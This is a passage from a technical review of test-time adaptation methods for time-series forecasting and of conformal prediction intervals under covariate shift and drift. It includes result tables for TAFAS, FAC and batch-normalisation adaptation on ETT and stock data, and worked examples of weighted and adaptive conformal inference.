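They therefore propose learning only from batches whose outcomes are all known, which is a strict requirement. With hourly data, 97 forecasts per batch and a 96-hour horizon, the last outcome arrives eight days after the batch starts. Wang and colleagues had to leave out 720-step forecasts of exchange rates because no batch was complete before the test data ended.

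The table shows some of the mean squared errors they report under this rule. FAC, their own method, splits a series into frequencies and learns a separate correction for each.

| Data, forecaster and steps ahead | No adaptation | TAFAS | FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, DLinear, 96 | 0.470 | 0.462 | 0.455 |
| ETTh1, PatchTST, 720 | 0.711 | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| ETTh2, FreTS, 720 | 0.412 | 0.381 | 0.379 |
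| ETTm1, PatchTST, 96 | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.353 |

Adaptation helped in most cases, but FAC's gains in these four ranged from 0.2% to 13%. The stricter rule of using only complete outcomes reduced accuracy only slightly. On ETTh1, TAFAS had almost the same error under this rule as under its original procedure, except at 720 steps with some forecasters.

*DBCM* (Jeon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that forecast errors are often similar across the variables in a data set. In a set of weather measurements, for example, the leading 30% of directions explained 98% of the variation in the errors. The method learns one shared correction and a small separate one for each variable. It lowered the average error by about 6% on three common forecasters, compared with about 4% for TAFAS. But the scores, as in TAFAS, include forecasts that the method revised after part of the outcome was known, so they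 may not apply to someone who has to act on the first forecast.

### When adaptation hurts

Some forecasting methods adapt without labels even though the true values arrive. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested two of these on a convolutional network in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*. One recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics from recent inputs. The other, which they regard as more aggressive, also adjusts the normalisation layers by gradient steps, as Tent does. Tent minimises the entropy of predicted classes, which numerical forecasts don't have, so for these the steps instead make the forecasts agree across slightly altered copies of an input window.

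Wu and colleagues tested the gradient updates on ETTh1 with an artificial gradual drift in mean and variance. They report, based on a plot of errors over time, that the updates reduced errors in the later part of the test, where the drift had accumulated. Their results table pairs each method with a different kind of shift, so it does not show how much any method helped.

For the financial series, Wu and colleagues trained the network on data up to 2016 to predict whether the next day's price would rise or fall, then tested it on data from 2020 to 2025.

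| Method | SPY | QQQ | Euro/dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| New batch statistics | 49.8% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Gradient updates | 51.2% | 46.3% | 51.6% |

QQQ and SPY are both funds that track American share indexes. With about 1,500 trading days, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most differences could be due to chance. The four-point drop in accuracy on QQQ is the clearest effect. In separate tests on daily losses rather than accuracy, gradient updates did significantly worse than no adaptation on both funds.

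Wu and colleagues recommend new batch statistics as the default for such data, but this conclusion is less secure. On SPY, the method was less accurate than no adaptation, although the test on daily losses favoured it. For the euro, the text reports a significant improvement, but under the paper's own sign convention the test statistic indicates a deterioration.

### Prediction intervals under a known covariate shift

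A user can adjust the intervals around the forecasts instead of changing the forecasts themselves. Conformal prediction builds these intervals from a model's errors on held-out labelled examples, called the calibration set. For a 90% interval, the user finds a distance that is at least as large as about 90% of these errors, then extends the interval that far above and below each new prediction. If the calibration and test examples come from the same distribution, the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time on average.

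Under covariate shift, the calibration errors come from a different mix of inputs than the test data. Suppose the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 for young people and between 0 and 30 for old people. If 80% of the calibration set is young, 90% of its errors are below 15. In a test population that is 80% old, intervals of ±15 around the predictions cover all of the young people but only half of the old, or 60% of everyone.

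Ryan Tibshirani and coauthors proposed weighted conformal prediction for this case in 2019. The method gives each calibration error a share proportional to its importance weight before finding the 90% point. With weights of 0.25 for the young and 4 for the old, the distance becomes 26.25. The intervals then cover all of the young and 87.5% of the old, which averages to 90%. The guarantee holds for the test population as a whole, not for each group.

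The method also has to allow for the new input, whose own error is unknown. If W is the sum of the calibration weights, a new input x receives the share

w(x) / ( W + w(x) ),

and the method treats its error as infinite. For an old person and 1,000 calibration examples, this share is only 0.4%. But if w(x) is above about 111, the share exceeds 10% and the 90% interval becomes infinitely wide. This is why the weighted method in the engineering benchmark abstained so often when training and test data did not overlap. The exact guarantee also requires the true weights and an unchanged labelling rule.

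### Adaptive intervals under drift

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, doesn't need these assumptions, but it does need the true values to arrive. It adjusts the interval's nominal miss rate after every outcome. Let α be the target miss rate, α_t the rate used to build the interval at step t, and err_t equal to 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. The update is

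α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ > 0 is the step size.

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and a current rate of 0.1, a miss lowers the rate to 0.055 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises it to 0.105 and narrows the next interval slightly. One miss cancels nine hits, which keeps the share of misses near 10%. After three misses in a row, the rate falls from 0.1 to −0.035, and the method gives an infinitely wide interval, which cannot miss.

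Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average miss rate = α + (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The rate α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ because it rises after an infinite interval and falls after an empty one. This bound ensures that the average miss rate approaches α however the data change. If α_t starts at 0.1 and the target α is 10%, the average miss rate over 1,000 steps is guaranteed to be within 1.9 percentage points of the target with γ = 0.05, and within 18 points with γ = 0.005. A larger step size γ lets the method respond faster but makes interval widths less stable.

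Late labels make the method slower to adapt. If daily forecasts look 30 days ahead, then after a break the forecaster issues 30 intervals before it can check the first one.

The guarantee applies only to long-run average coverage, not to coverage at any particular time. Suppose γ = 0.0005, and the intervals contain the true value on each of 900 calm days and miss it on each of the 100 crisis days that follow. The hits raise α_t from 0.1 to 0.145, and the misses bring it back to 0.1. Coverage over the 1,000 days is 90%, which meets the target, even though it is zero throughout the crisis.
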